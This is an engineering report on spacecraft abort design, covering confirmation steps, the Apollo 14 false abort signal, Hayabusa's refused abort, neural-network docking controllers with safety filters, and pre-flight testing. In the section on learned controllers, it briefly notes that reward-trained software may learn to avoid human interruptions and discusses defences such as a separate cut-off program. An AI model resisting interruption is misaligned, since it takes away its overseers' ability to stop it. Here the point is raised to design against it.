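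The responses work better in combination. The ship could stop first, which takes only a few seconds at this speed, then reject the old command and list the options. If no answer came within a minute, it would back away. Pausing directly behind the station would use almost no propellant. If the thruster fault prevented the ship from holding position, it would have to back away at once, using the thrusters still considered reliable.

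### NASA's rules on confirmation and speed

NASA's standards require checks on critical commands, but also require emergency responses to be accessible and timely. *10.0 Crew Interfaces* (2025) requires the system to ask for confirmation before completing critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive commands, and an abort can be all four. It also requires a manual way to start emergency responses without relying on a display, such as a fixed button on a panel. *SWE-134* requires two independent actions before an operator can override the software, but also requires the software to respond to a problem in time to prevent a hazard.

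NASA's human-rating standard, which covers spacecraft that carry people, also requires the system to survive at least one accidental action by an operator without a catastrophic event. This protection must cover actions by ground controllers and remain after any single system failure. NASA's *HR-7142*, its guidance on launch aborts ordered from the ground, calls for a fast and decisive response. For small projects, it suggests an abort button with a confirmation pop-up.

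A confirmation pop-up could use up much of the available time. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, ground staff traditionally had three to five seconds to stop a failing rocket. Sending the command left about 2.5 seconds of that to interpret the data and decide. A one-second confirmation would take 40% of that decision time, though these figures are for destroying a rocket rather than saving a crew.

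Whether confirmation reduces the risk depends on how dangerous an unnecessary abort would be. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that someone presses the button by accident in one approach in 2,000 and needs it in one in 500. Confirmation stops every accidental abort, but the delay causes 1% of the necessary ones to fail, with the loss of the vehicle:

- The delay causes a loss in 1/500 × 1% = one approach in 50,000.
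- If an abort has a 0.15% risk, accidental presses without confirmation cause a loss in about one approach in 1.3 million.
- If an abort has a 5% risk, they cause a loss in one approach in 40,000.

Confirmation therefore makes the safer abort more dangerous overall and the riskier one slightly less so.

The human-rating standard allows this distinction because it prohibits only catastrophic outcomes. If a ship can back away safely and return the next day, an accidental press does not break the rule. The same press could be catastrophic after several thrusters have failed, as they did on Starliner. Designers could therefore let one press start the abort on a healthy vehicle and require a second action once a failure has made the abort dangerous. NASA's *HR-34* has a similar rule for redundant control systems. It allows one command to switch off a system while a backup is available, but requires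 two separate commands to switch off the backup once the primary system is off.

Arming the abort in advance removes most of the remaining conflict. The crew lifts a cover or turns a switch when the approach enters a phase in which they may need the abort, and a single press then starts it. These are two independent actions, but only the second happens during the emergency. The crew may forget to arm the abort, or leave it armed after aborting is no longer safe, so the software should prompt them at the start of each phase and disarm the button at the end. Pressing two buttons at once, which *SWE-134* gives as an example of two independent actions, takes no preparation but may require a pilot to let go of the hand controller.

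The crew also needs to know what the abort button will do. A display beside it could read "back away, available for 40 seconds" and change as the approach continues. The software would run its safety checks continuously, so the results would be ready when someone pressed the button. If the display's position data stopped updating, the display would have to show this, as NASA requires for any stale reading.

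In one case, NASA's published rule requires the system to delay a human command. If safety staff order the destruction of a rocket carrying a crew, the spacecraft must start its launch abort automatically, and the rocket must delay its destruction long enough for the abort to succeed. A capsule that pulls away with a relative acceleration of 40 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure) gets 180 metres away from the rocket in a three-second delay.

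### Apollo 14's false abort signal

In February 1971, about three hours before Apollo 14's lunar module was due to start its descent to the Moon, controllers noticed a signal that someone had pressed the abort button, though nobody had. The signal disappeared when the crew tapped the panel but later came back, apparently because a loose piece of metal was floating inside the switch. Don Eyles, who had written the code that monitored the button, explains in *In Their Own Words* that the signal did nothing in orbit, but during the descent it would have sent Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell back up before anyone could react. They would have been safe, but the mission would have been over.

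The software was designed to act on an abort command at once. *Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) describes how the computer checked four times a second whether a stored setting allowed aborts, then looked for a signal from the buttons. The first signal it found would start an abort program.

Turning off the setting seemed the obvious solution, but the computer turned it back on 0.2 seconds after the engine started. The crew would have been exposed to a false abort for the few seconds they needed to turn it off again. Eyles found another way in. The monitor also ignored the buttons if an abort was already in progress, so the crew could make the computer register one that wasn't happening:

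1. Before ignition, Mitchell entered the number of an abort program in the place where the computer recorded which program was running.
2. This false entry also prevented the computer from raising the engine to full thrust after 26 seconds, so Shepard did it by hand.
3. Mitchell switched on the descent guidance, then turned off the setting that allowed aborts.
4. He restored the correct program number, and Shepard moved his throttle to minimum so that the computer could control the engine.

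Engineers tested the procedure in simulators before controllers read it to the crew. It took 61 keystrokes and a few manual steps. Shepard was two seconds late with the throttle, but the landing succeeded.

The patch made a real abort slower. Mitchell would have needed at least 16 keystrokes to allow aborts again before he could use the computer's abort programs. The matching sequence to disable aborts had taken him about ten seconds. For the example lander used earlier, which descends at 10 metres per second, an extra ten seconds would raise the minimum height for an abort from 53 to 153 metres, and a typing mistake would raise it further.

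Under the decision rule for aborts, the patch was still a reasonable choice. The false signal had already come back once, and another during the descent would certainly have ended the landing. A confirmation step in the original software could also have protected the mission, but it would have slowed every real abort. Two separate contacts inside the button, both of which had to close, would have kept a single piece of metal from triggering an abort without adding any delay.

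### Hayabusa's refused escape

The Japanese probe Hayabusa did not carry out an abort that its own software had commanded during a descent to the asteroid Itokawa on 20 November 2005. JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) reports that the probe's obstacle sensor detected some kind of reflected light, which triggered a command to stop descending and climb. The software then found that the probe's attitude was outside the limits set for accelerating away from the surface, so it continued the descent as the safer choice.

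Hayabusa bounced twice, at about 10 centimetres per second, and then rested on Itokawa for about half an hour until controllers ordered an emergency take-off. JAXA identified no serious damage at the time. Firing the engines while the probe was badly tilted could have pushed it sideways or into the ground, so refusing the abort seems to have been right. But refusing was much less dangerous on Itokawa than it would have been on the Moon, where stronger gravity would have made an uncontrolled landing far faster.

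The software handled the consequences of its refusal less well. It had given up the normal descent and did not fully return to that plan when it cancelled the escape, so it never activated the sensor that should have detected touchdown. As a result, the probe landed without firing the projectile meant to knock loose a sample. Software that refuses an abort has to switch to another complete plan, including the steps that the abort would have made unnecessary.

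Hayabusa also sent no explanation when it refused the abort. As planned, it had stopped sending detailed data and was transmitting only a simple beacon. It also landed while controllers were switching ground stations. On 21 November, the team still believed that it had not landed. With a distinct tone for "abort refused", like the urgency tones on Deep Space 1, they could have found out sooner if a station had been receiving the signal.

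For the second landing, a few days later, the team stopped the obstacle sensor from triggering an abort. Matogawa (2005), in *The Longest Day of “HAYABUSA”*, writes that the sensor had interrupted earlier rehearsals even at its lowest detection setting. The probe would still abort if its laser altimeter lost sight of Itokawa, if two of its four short-range laser beams failed, or if it tilted more than 60 degrees relative to the surface. The sensor detected an obstacle again, but the probe kept descending and ran its sampling sequence. Like the engineers on Apollo 14, the team disabled a trigger that gave false alarms, but they kept other automatic aborts.

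Hayabusa had carried out an earlier human abort command without this complication, when it was farther from the asteroid. During a rehearsal on 4 November, its computer detected anomalous navigation data at about 700 metres, and controllers sent an abort command. JAXA reports that the probe cancelled its remaining steps, fired its engines and climbed. At that distance, there was little reason for the software to override the command.

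### Whether a human stop should always win

The best argument for always obeying an operator's abort command is that a faulty spacecraft may also misjudge whether the abort is safe. DART's navigation data showed it moving away from its target when the two collided. If someone had been able to order an abort, software that checked the order against this data could have found no danger. An operator may also have evidence the spacecraft lacks, such as a view through a window.

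NASA's human-rating standard supports this view for crews on board. It requires manual control except during part of the climb through the atmosphere. Under the standard, a crew that can only choose among options offered by the automated guidance does not have manual control. The partial control suggested earlier for Starship's lunar lander would therefore not seem to satisfy the requirement by itself.

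NASA's published rule on overrides, which is repeated in its software handbook, requires that the crew be able to override automation, including an automated abort, only when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". Each programme must decide with NASA's independent technical authorities how to apply this rule before the flight, although whether an override is safe may depend on failures that nobody has anticipated.

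The software should also refuse less often when operators are rarely wrong, because a larger share of its objections will then be mistaken, just as most alarms for rare emergencies are false. With the example alarm detector used earlier, about 84% of the software's objections would be right if one abort command in 20 were dangerous, but only a third would be right if one in 200 were. Well-trained operators with good displays should therefore face fewer refusals, even if the checking software is excellent.

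Designers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating the decision to stop from the choice of manoeuvre. When a person orders a stop, the software should always abandon the planned operation, but it can take a short, fixed time to choose the safest way to do so. Adapting a command is usually better than refusing it, because even a poorly adapted command moves the spacecraft toward safety more often than continuing the operation does. If the software finds no safe abort, it should report this and continue only as far as necessary, as Hayabusa did.

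A crew on board should also have a second command that forces the exact manoeuvre they asked for, after the display has shown where it is likely to lead. Requiring two independent actions, as in *SWE-134*, suits this command well. The case for giving distant controllers such a command is weaker, since their data may be minutes old. A forced command from Earth should carry an expiry time and the conditions under which it still applies.

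### Learned controllers and safety filters

Engineers are now training neural networks to fly dockings. It is much harder to predict how a network will treat an abort, because it learns to choose thruster commands from examples or many simulated flights instead of following rules that an engineer can read. *Stanford Engineers Teach Spacecraft to Dream Their Way to the Space Station* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a controller that learned how spacecraft move and predicts dozens of possible futures before it acts. One reason to use learning is that conventional image-processing software can fail when sunlight glints off a solar panel.

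Training can also affect how a controller responds to being stopped. Software that learns from rewards may learn to avoid human interruptions if they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that some learning methods already prevent this and that engineers can modify others to do so. A simpler precaution for a spacecraft is to send the abort command to a separate program that can cut the controller off from the thrusters, as the ATV's safety monitor could do with its main computers.

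A separate, simpler program can also supervise the network during normal flight, an approach called run-time assurance. This monitor checks whether the spacecraft would remain safe after carrying out a command from the network. If not, the monitor changes the command or switches to a backup controller. Engineers try to prove that the monitor works so that they don't have to prove the same about the network.

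Suppose a ship is 2 metres from the edge of a keep-out zone and approaching it at 0.25 metres per second. It can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared, and the network asks it to accelerate by the same amount for one second. Ignoring orbital motion, the ship would then be 1.74 metres from the edge and moving at 0.27 metres per second. It would need:

0.27² / (2 × 0.02) ≈ 1.82 metres

At the network's commanded acceleration, the ship could no longer stop in time, so the monitor has to intervene. It could order full braking, but a filter that makes the smallest safe change would only cut the acceleration to about 0.014 metres per second squared. The ship could then still stop in time, and the network would keep control.

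*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a filter of this kind in a simulated docking. The spacecraft starts 40 to 110 metres away and has to reach a point 3 metres outside a keep-out sphere with a 5-metre radius. The sphere lies between the spacecraft and that point, so a direct path would go through it. The filter adjusts each thrust command to keep the spacecraft out, but the paper calls this "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a poor enough network can still miss the dock. For example, the spacecraft might stay outside the sphere but run out of propellant before docking.

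The monitor may contain a neural network too. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) trained one to estimate the combinations of position, speed and orientation from which a spacecraft can still reach the port without a collision. In simulations from a wide range of starting conditions, the spacecraft docked 98.88% of the time and collided in fewer than 1% of attempts. The learned controller chose each command in 16 milliseconds. A more conventional method, which calculated the best path at every step, succeeded in 83% of attempts and needed almost 13 seconds to choose each command, about 40% of the time the learned controller took for a whole docking.

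These results are impressive for a controller but not yet for a safety monitor. A collision rate just under 1% would be almost 100 times the limit of one in 10,000 in ESA's guidelines. The comparison is harsh because a real mission would start from a planned position and have a separate escape burn. But a monitor trained on data to judge what is safe can be wrong in ways that are hard to find, which is the problem run-time assurance was meant to solve.

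Engineers can also limit the network's role. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) examines a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft on which a conventional controller calculates the thrust and the network adds a correction. If the monitor detected a problem, it could remove the correction and leave the spacecraft under the conventional controller, which engineers already understand.

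If every thrust command passes through a safety filter, the filter will alter a pilot's commands as well as the network's. This would protect an astronaut who misjudged a braking distance, but a filter working from a wrong position estimate could block the burn needed to avoid a collision. On a crewed spacecraft, the abort and the manual controls therefore need a path to the thrusters that bypasses the filter, and a display that clearly shows when the bypass is in use.

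## Testing the handover and abort design before flight

Before a crew depends on these alerts, handovers and aborts, someone who did not design them has to judge whether they work. *HR-39*, a page on autonomous operation in NASA's software handbook, recommends independent checks, written pass or fail criteria, and witnesses at tests of safety-critical software. The reviewer can ask the design team for five tests: simulate aborts from points throughout the flight, feed faults to the alert logic, put real operators in a simulator, combine failures, and finally demonstrate the aborts in space.

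### Aborts at every moment of the flight

Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar missions, has an escape motor that pulls the crew away from a failing rocket. In *Full-Envelope Launch Abort System Performance Analysis Methodology*, Aubuchon explains that engineers used to simulate 2,000 aborts at each of six points in the climb. At each point, they varied factors such as the motor's thrust and the state of the atmosphere, but not the moment of the abort. They had expected some of the worst results at Mach 1, the speed of sound.

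They then let the abort start at a random moment in the 243 seconds between launch and the planned release of the escape system. In 199,989 runs, the capsule was most likely to tumble if the abort began 64 to 66 seconds after launch, between Mach 1 and the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure. Engineers had tested both of those points but not the time between them.

The problem was not visible in the averages, where 99.84% of aborts avoided tumbling by the old method and 99.92% by the new one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results plotted against time.

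Too few runs can also miss a dangerous interval. With 10,000 runs, only about 82 fall in each two-second interval. If 1% of the aborts in one interval fail, the chance of seeing no failure there is 0.99⁸² ≈ 44%. Aubuchon calculated that 90% confidence in every interval would take almost 250,000 runs, but thought that about 50,000 might be enough for comparing designs.

Orion's sweep measured only how well the abort worked. To find the abort window, the team also has to simulate each fault without an abort and plot the two risks together. It should vary the fault and the delay as well. The earlier example of a lander descending at 10 metres per second shows how much this matters. Losing 10% of its thrust cuts its net upward acceleration from 1.5 to about 1.19 metres per second squared, because gravity is unchanged. The minimum height for an abort is then:

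| Delay before the engine responds | Full thrust | 10% less thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 43 m | 52 m |
| 2 seconds | 53 m | 62 m |
| 4 seconds | 73 m | 82 m |

If designers checked only a 2-second delay at full thrust, they might allow aborts down to 60 metres. In three of these six cases, a spacecraft that aborted at that height would hit the surface.

The design fails this test if the software still offers an abort after aborting has become riskier than continuing. It also fails if both risks exceed the mission's limit at the same time, because the crew then has no safe choice. In that case, designers have to change the flight path or the vehicle.

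### Faults in the alert logic

In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues estimate the chances of false and missed abort calls for NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Orion. They sort sensor failures by whether the reading drops to zero, jumps to the top of its scale or settles somewhere in between.

Their worked example is a trigger for low tank pressure, in which each flight computer averages four sensors. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the normal pressure is 100, the top of the scale is 150, and the trigger calls for an abort when the average falls below 70:

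| Injected fault | True pressure | Average reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads zero | 100 | 75 | No call, correctly |
| Two sensors read zero | 100 | 50 | False call |
| One sensor sticks at 150 | 60 | 82.5 | Missed emergency |
| One sensor drifts to 105 | 60 | 71.25 | Missed emergency |

In the example architecture, each pair of sensors shares an electronics unit, so a single failed unit could make both sensors faulty and cause the false call. A team that injected faults into one sensor at a time would never see this failure.

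Software that discards suspect readings before averaging the rest can prevent these errors, although a slow drift is hard to distinguish from a real change. Melcher and colleagues calculate the error rates with and without this software, which shows whether it is worth the added complexity. They recommend leaving a trigger out of the design if its error rates are high.

The method uses fault trees, which are diagrams that combine the probabilities of individual failures. The data in its example are partly fictitious. The team still has to inject the faults into the flight software and count the errors. It should also check the deadline in each resulting alert.

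### Operators who don't know when a fault will come

Emergencies in flight are rare, so a realistic trial has only a few unannounced faults in long, ordinary shifts. Some shifts should have no faults, and others should have a false alarm or a problem the operator ought to leave to the automation.

Before the trials, engineers should write down which actions would be safe at each moment. An operator succeeds only if they choose one of these actions early enough for it to take effect before the point of no return. In the earlier example of a docking with a thruster stuck open, operators have 35 seconds to understand the problem and act. Suppose that in 100 trials they take 12 seconds on average, but four send the right command too late, five send a dangerous one and one never responds. Then 10% of the trials are failures, even though the average time is well within the limit.

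The team can also freeze the simulation and ask participants what the vehicle will do next, since someone who doesn't know may still press the right button by luck.

Tests with few trials usually miss the slowest responses. Suppose one response in 100 takes longer than 40 seconds. In 20 trials, the chance that no response takes that long is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. A team that based its time budget on the slowest of those 20 responses would probably allow too little time.

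### How many successes are enough

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, a team needs enough successes that a system with a 1% failure rate would have had no more than a 5% chance of producing them:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. Stricter claims need many more:

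| Failure rate the team wants to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

If the team plans to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim. The team cannot fix the fault behind a failure, delete that trial and keep counting, because the earlier successes came from a different design.

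A computer can run 30,000 simulations, enough to test a design against ESA's limit of one collision in 10,000 approaches, but operators can't complete that many trials. If a programme can run only 59 operator trials, it should assume that people may fail one time in 20 and design the vehicle to survive that. The trials also have to be independent. If the same six controllers carry out 299 trials, the trials aren't independent, because one controller's bad habit could affect about 50 of them.

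False calls can do so much harm that the team has to rule out even a very low rate. Showing that they occur in fewer than one in 100,000 checks takes about 300,000 checks of healthy data, or 83 hours at one check a second. The team should collect far more than that, from every phase of flight, because readings taken a second apart are nearly identical.

All these figures apply only to the kinds of situation that the team simulated. Suppose its scenarios cover 98% of the emergencies that will occur in flight, and the system fails in half of the rest. Even after 299 successes, the overall failure rate could be as high as:

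0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 2%

That is twice the rate the team had claimed to rule out, and more simulations of the same kind would not reveal it. The Starliner crew's training had such a gap in 2024 because it did not cover partly working thrusters.

Records from earlier flights can give a rough idea of how much is missing from the list of faults. In Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method, the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of faults recorded. If six of a programme's 60 recorded faults were the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 10%. The team can also ask outside engineers to invent faults without telling the designers what they are. If those faults often defeat the design, the original list was too narrow.

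### Two failures at once

A vehicle that can survive either of two faults alone may not survive both together. Suppose the ship with the stuck thruster from the earlier example is now 2 metres from the port, closing at 0.07 metres per second, and about 10 seconds from the point of no return. The software takes 5 seconds to detect the fault and 3 more to act, so it stops the ship with 2 seconds to spare.

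Now suppose an operator is flying the ship by radio and the link fails at the same moment as the thruster. Under the earlier scheme for lending control, the automation waits 6 seconds before taking over. If it starts looking for faults only then, it acts after 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 seconds. By then the ship has travelled 1.96 metres and is about to hit the port at 0.21 metres per second, three times its planned speed. The design would have passed a test of either failure alone. If the automation kept looking for faults while the operator flew, it could act after 9 seconds, about a second before the point of no return.

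A list of 30 faults contains 435 pairs, and the result can depend on when each fault occurs. The team can simulate many of these automatically, but it should examine some pairs closely:

- two failures with a common cause, such as a power supply that feeds both a sensor and its backup;
- a failure of the vehicle and a failure of the response to it, such as a bad thruster during a loss of signal.

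NASA requires a crewed vehicle to keep its crew alive without help from Earth, and its guidance extends this to cases where the crew cannot act. The combined tests should therefore include an emergency in which nobody responds, and the design fails if the vehicle keeps waiting for a command.

### How Jules Verne earned permission to dock

Europe's first ATV cargo ship, Jules Verne, had to demonstrate its aborts in space before the station partners would let it dock. De Pasquale, in *Atv Jules Verne*, gives three rules for the flight. The ship had to demonstrate each function before relying on it in a safety-critical operation, the success criteria had to show that the ship was behaving safely, and the demonstrations themselves had to be safe.

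| Date in 2008 | Distance from the station | What the ship demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 28 March | Far away | Attitude control, satellite navigation and a burn resembling an ESCAPE; on 14 March, the full collision avoidance manoeuvre |
| 29 March | 3.5 kilometres | Navigation relative to the station, then ESCAPE |
| 31 March | About 150 metres, then 11 metres | RETREAT, HOLD and RESUME; laser navigation; RETREAT and ESCAPE on the crew's command |
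| 3 April | Contact | Docking |

Engineers tested the collision avoidance manoeuvre in steps. The independent safety computer first fired the thrusters briefly to show that it could control them. In the full manoeuvre, the ship turned and steadied itself in under 75 seconds, then changed its speed by about 5.5 metres per second. Controllers had to estimate the result from the ground, because the main system stopped sending its guidance data when the safety computer took over. ESA had NASA staff in the control room in Toulouse, and the American and Russian station control centres also followed the test.

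The ESCAPE on 29 March was within 3 centimetres per second of the commanded velocity change. Two days later, 12 metres from the port, the ship had a sideways error of less than 10 centimetres and already met the mechanical limits for docking. Controllers checked the ship's navigation against independent measurements, including those of the Russian Kurs radar, using criteria agreed beforehand. European, American and Russian teams reviewed the results after each stage. *Impressive dress-rehearsal for Jules Verne ATV* (2008) reports that station managers would also see the data from the last rehearsal before approving a docking attempt.

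ESA's *Jules Verne* describes an early plan in which the ship would have performed the collision avoidance manoeuvre only 20 metres from the station. Moving the test far away meant that the ship could not hit the station if something failed, but it made the test less realistic. The last 11 metres of the approach also remained untested until the docking. De Pasquale argues that this was acceptable because the ship used the same guidance modes there as in the preceding metres.

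One successful abort is very weak statistical evidence, since it rules out only failure rates of 95% or more at the usual confidence level. It was more useful as a check on the simulations. The turn before the burn closely matched the simulations' average result, which gave engineers more reason to believe the thousands of aborts they can run only on a computer.

### Test flights that leave things out

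NASA's new lunar landers may carry people before all their systems have been tested on the Moon. Spaceflight Now reports that uncrewed landings will precede the crewed landings NASA hopes to make in 2028. NASA's Inspector General found in March 2026 that these test landers can omit life support and airlocks, and that Starship can also omit its elevator, according to SpacePolicyOnline. The elevator is the crew's only way back up to a cabin 115 feet (35 metres) above the ground. If the test landers omit these systems, nobody will have tried the elevator on a tilted lander on the Moon, and engineers won't have seen how lunar dust affects life support.

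NASA officials told the Inspector General that they had weighed risk, cost and schedule before excluding life support. According to Gizmodo, they also say the programme follows NASA's "test like you fly" guidance, which calls for tests as close as possible to the real flight. Leaving out life support is easier to defend for a test of landing navigation, which can succeed without a breathable cabin.

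Relying on the test is harder to defend for aborts because the test landers will not weigh the same as the crewed ones, and weight changes how quickly a lander can stop falling. If the example lander were 10% lighter with the same thrust, it could stop from 10 metres per second in 27 metres instead of 33. Engineers would have to correct for this difference before using the test to set a minimum abort height.

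The return to orbit is a larger gap. NASA's original contract did not require SpaceX's test lander to leave the surface. NASA later required it to lift off, but not to reach orbit. Blue Origin's lander must reach orbit, but neither company has to demonstrate the whole trip from the surface to a docking. A crew that aborts a descent depends on the same climb and docking. The Earth-orbit flight planned for 2027 should test part of this by bringing Orion together with one or both landers, but it cannot test a climb from the Moon. NASA should require at least one uncrewed return to lunar orbit by each type of lander before a crew relies on it.

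Starliner's test flights exposed thruster problems in 2019 and 2022, but NASA flew a crew in 2024 without resolving them. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck closed during a countdown for the second flight in August 2021, and Boeing replaced the whole service module. The stuck valves stopped the launch, whereas a mission could still count as a success after a thruster failed in flight. A reviewer should treat an unexplained failure as a failed test even if the spacecraft lands safely.

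According to SpaceQ, the investigators' lessons include making ground tests better represent flight conditions and taking more frequent measurements from the spacecraft. Boeing is adding a faster data recorder to measure thruster performance, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026).

Starliner-1, the next uncrewed flight, had not launched by 27 October 2026, when *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gave its launch date as January 2027. Controllers plan to exercise the thrusters thoroughly on the way to the station to find out whether Boeing's changes keep them cooler.

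This flight will not test every repair. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that Boeing and NASA will finish redesigning the service module's thruster valves only after the flight. Boeing will also install new crew module thrusters later. The next planned flight, in 2028, carries astronauts, so under this plan the new valves would first fly with a crew aboard. Ground tests could justify that if they reproduce the heat and firing patterns of a real approach. Earlier tests did not do this well enough, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that the new tests do before agreeing to fly a crew.

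### Acceptance checklist

The reviewer should approve the design only if every statement in the right-hand column is true.

| Subject | Condition for approval |
|---|---|
| Abort timing | The team simulated each fault with and without an abort, at random times throughout the flight, and plotted both risks |
| Abort limits | The software stops offering each abort before it becomes riskier than continuing, even with the slowest expected response and the weakest expected thrust |
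| Safe options | At every moment, at least one choice meets the mission's risk limit |
| Missed calls | The team made sensors fail to zero, to full scale and to values between, singly and through shared parts, and the missed calls stayed within the limit |
| False calls | The team ran enough healthy data from every phase to support the claimed rate |
| Alerts | Each message gives the correct deadline, the options and what the vehicle will do without an answer |
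| Operators | They did not know when a fault would come, and the team counted late, wrong and missing responses as failures |
| Time budget | It uses a slow percentile of these operators' times and includes every delay |
| Combined failures | The vehicle reaches a safe state when a fault coincides with a loss of signal and nobody answers |
| Number of trials | It supports the claimed failure rate, and the team started the count again after each relevant change |
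| Unforeseen faults | Outside engineers tried faults that the designers had not seen, and the team resolved every failure |
| Flight demonstration | The vehicle flew each abort at a safe distance before relying on it, and met criteria written beforehand |
| Differences from the crewed vehicle | The team listed everything the test vehicle lacked and tested it another way |
| Earlier anomalies | Engineers have explained each one and tested the repair in realistic conditions |
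| Remaining risk | A named person outside the design team has signed a written statement of it |
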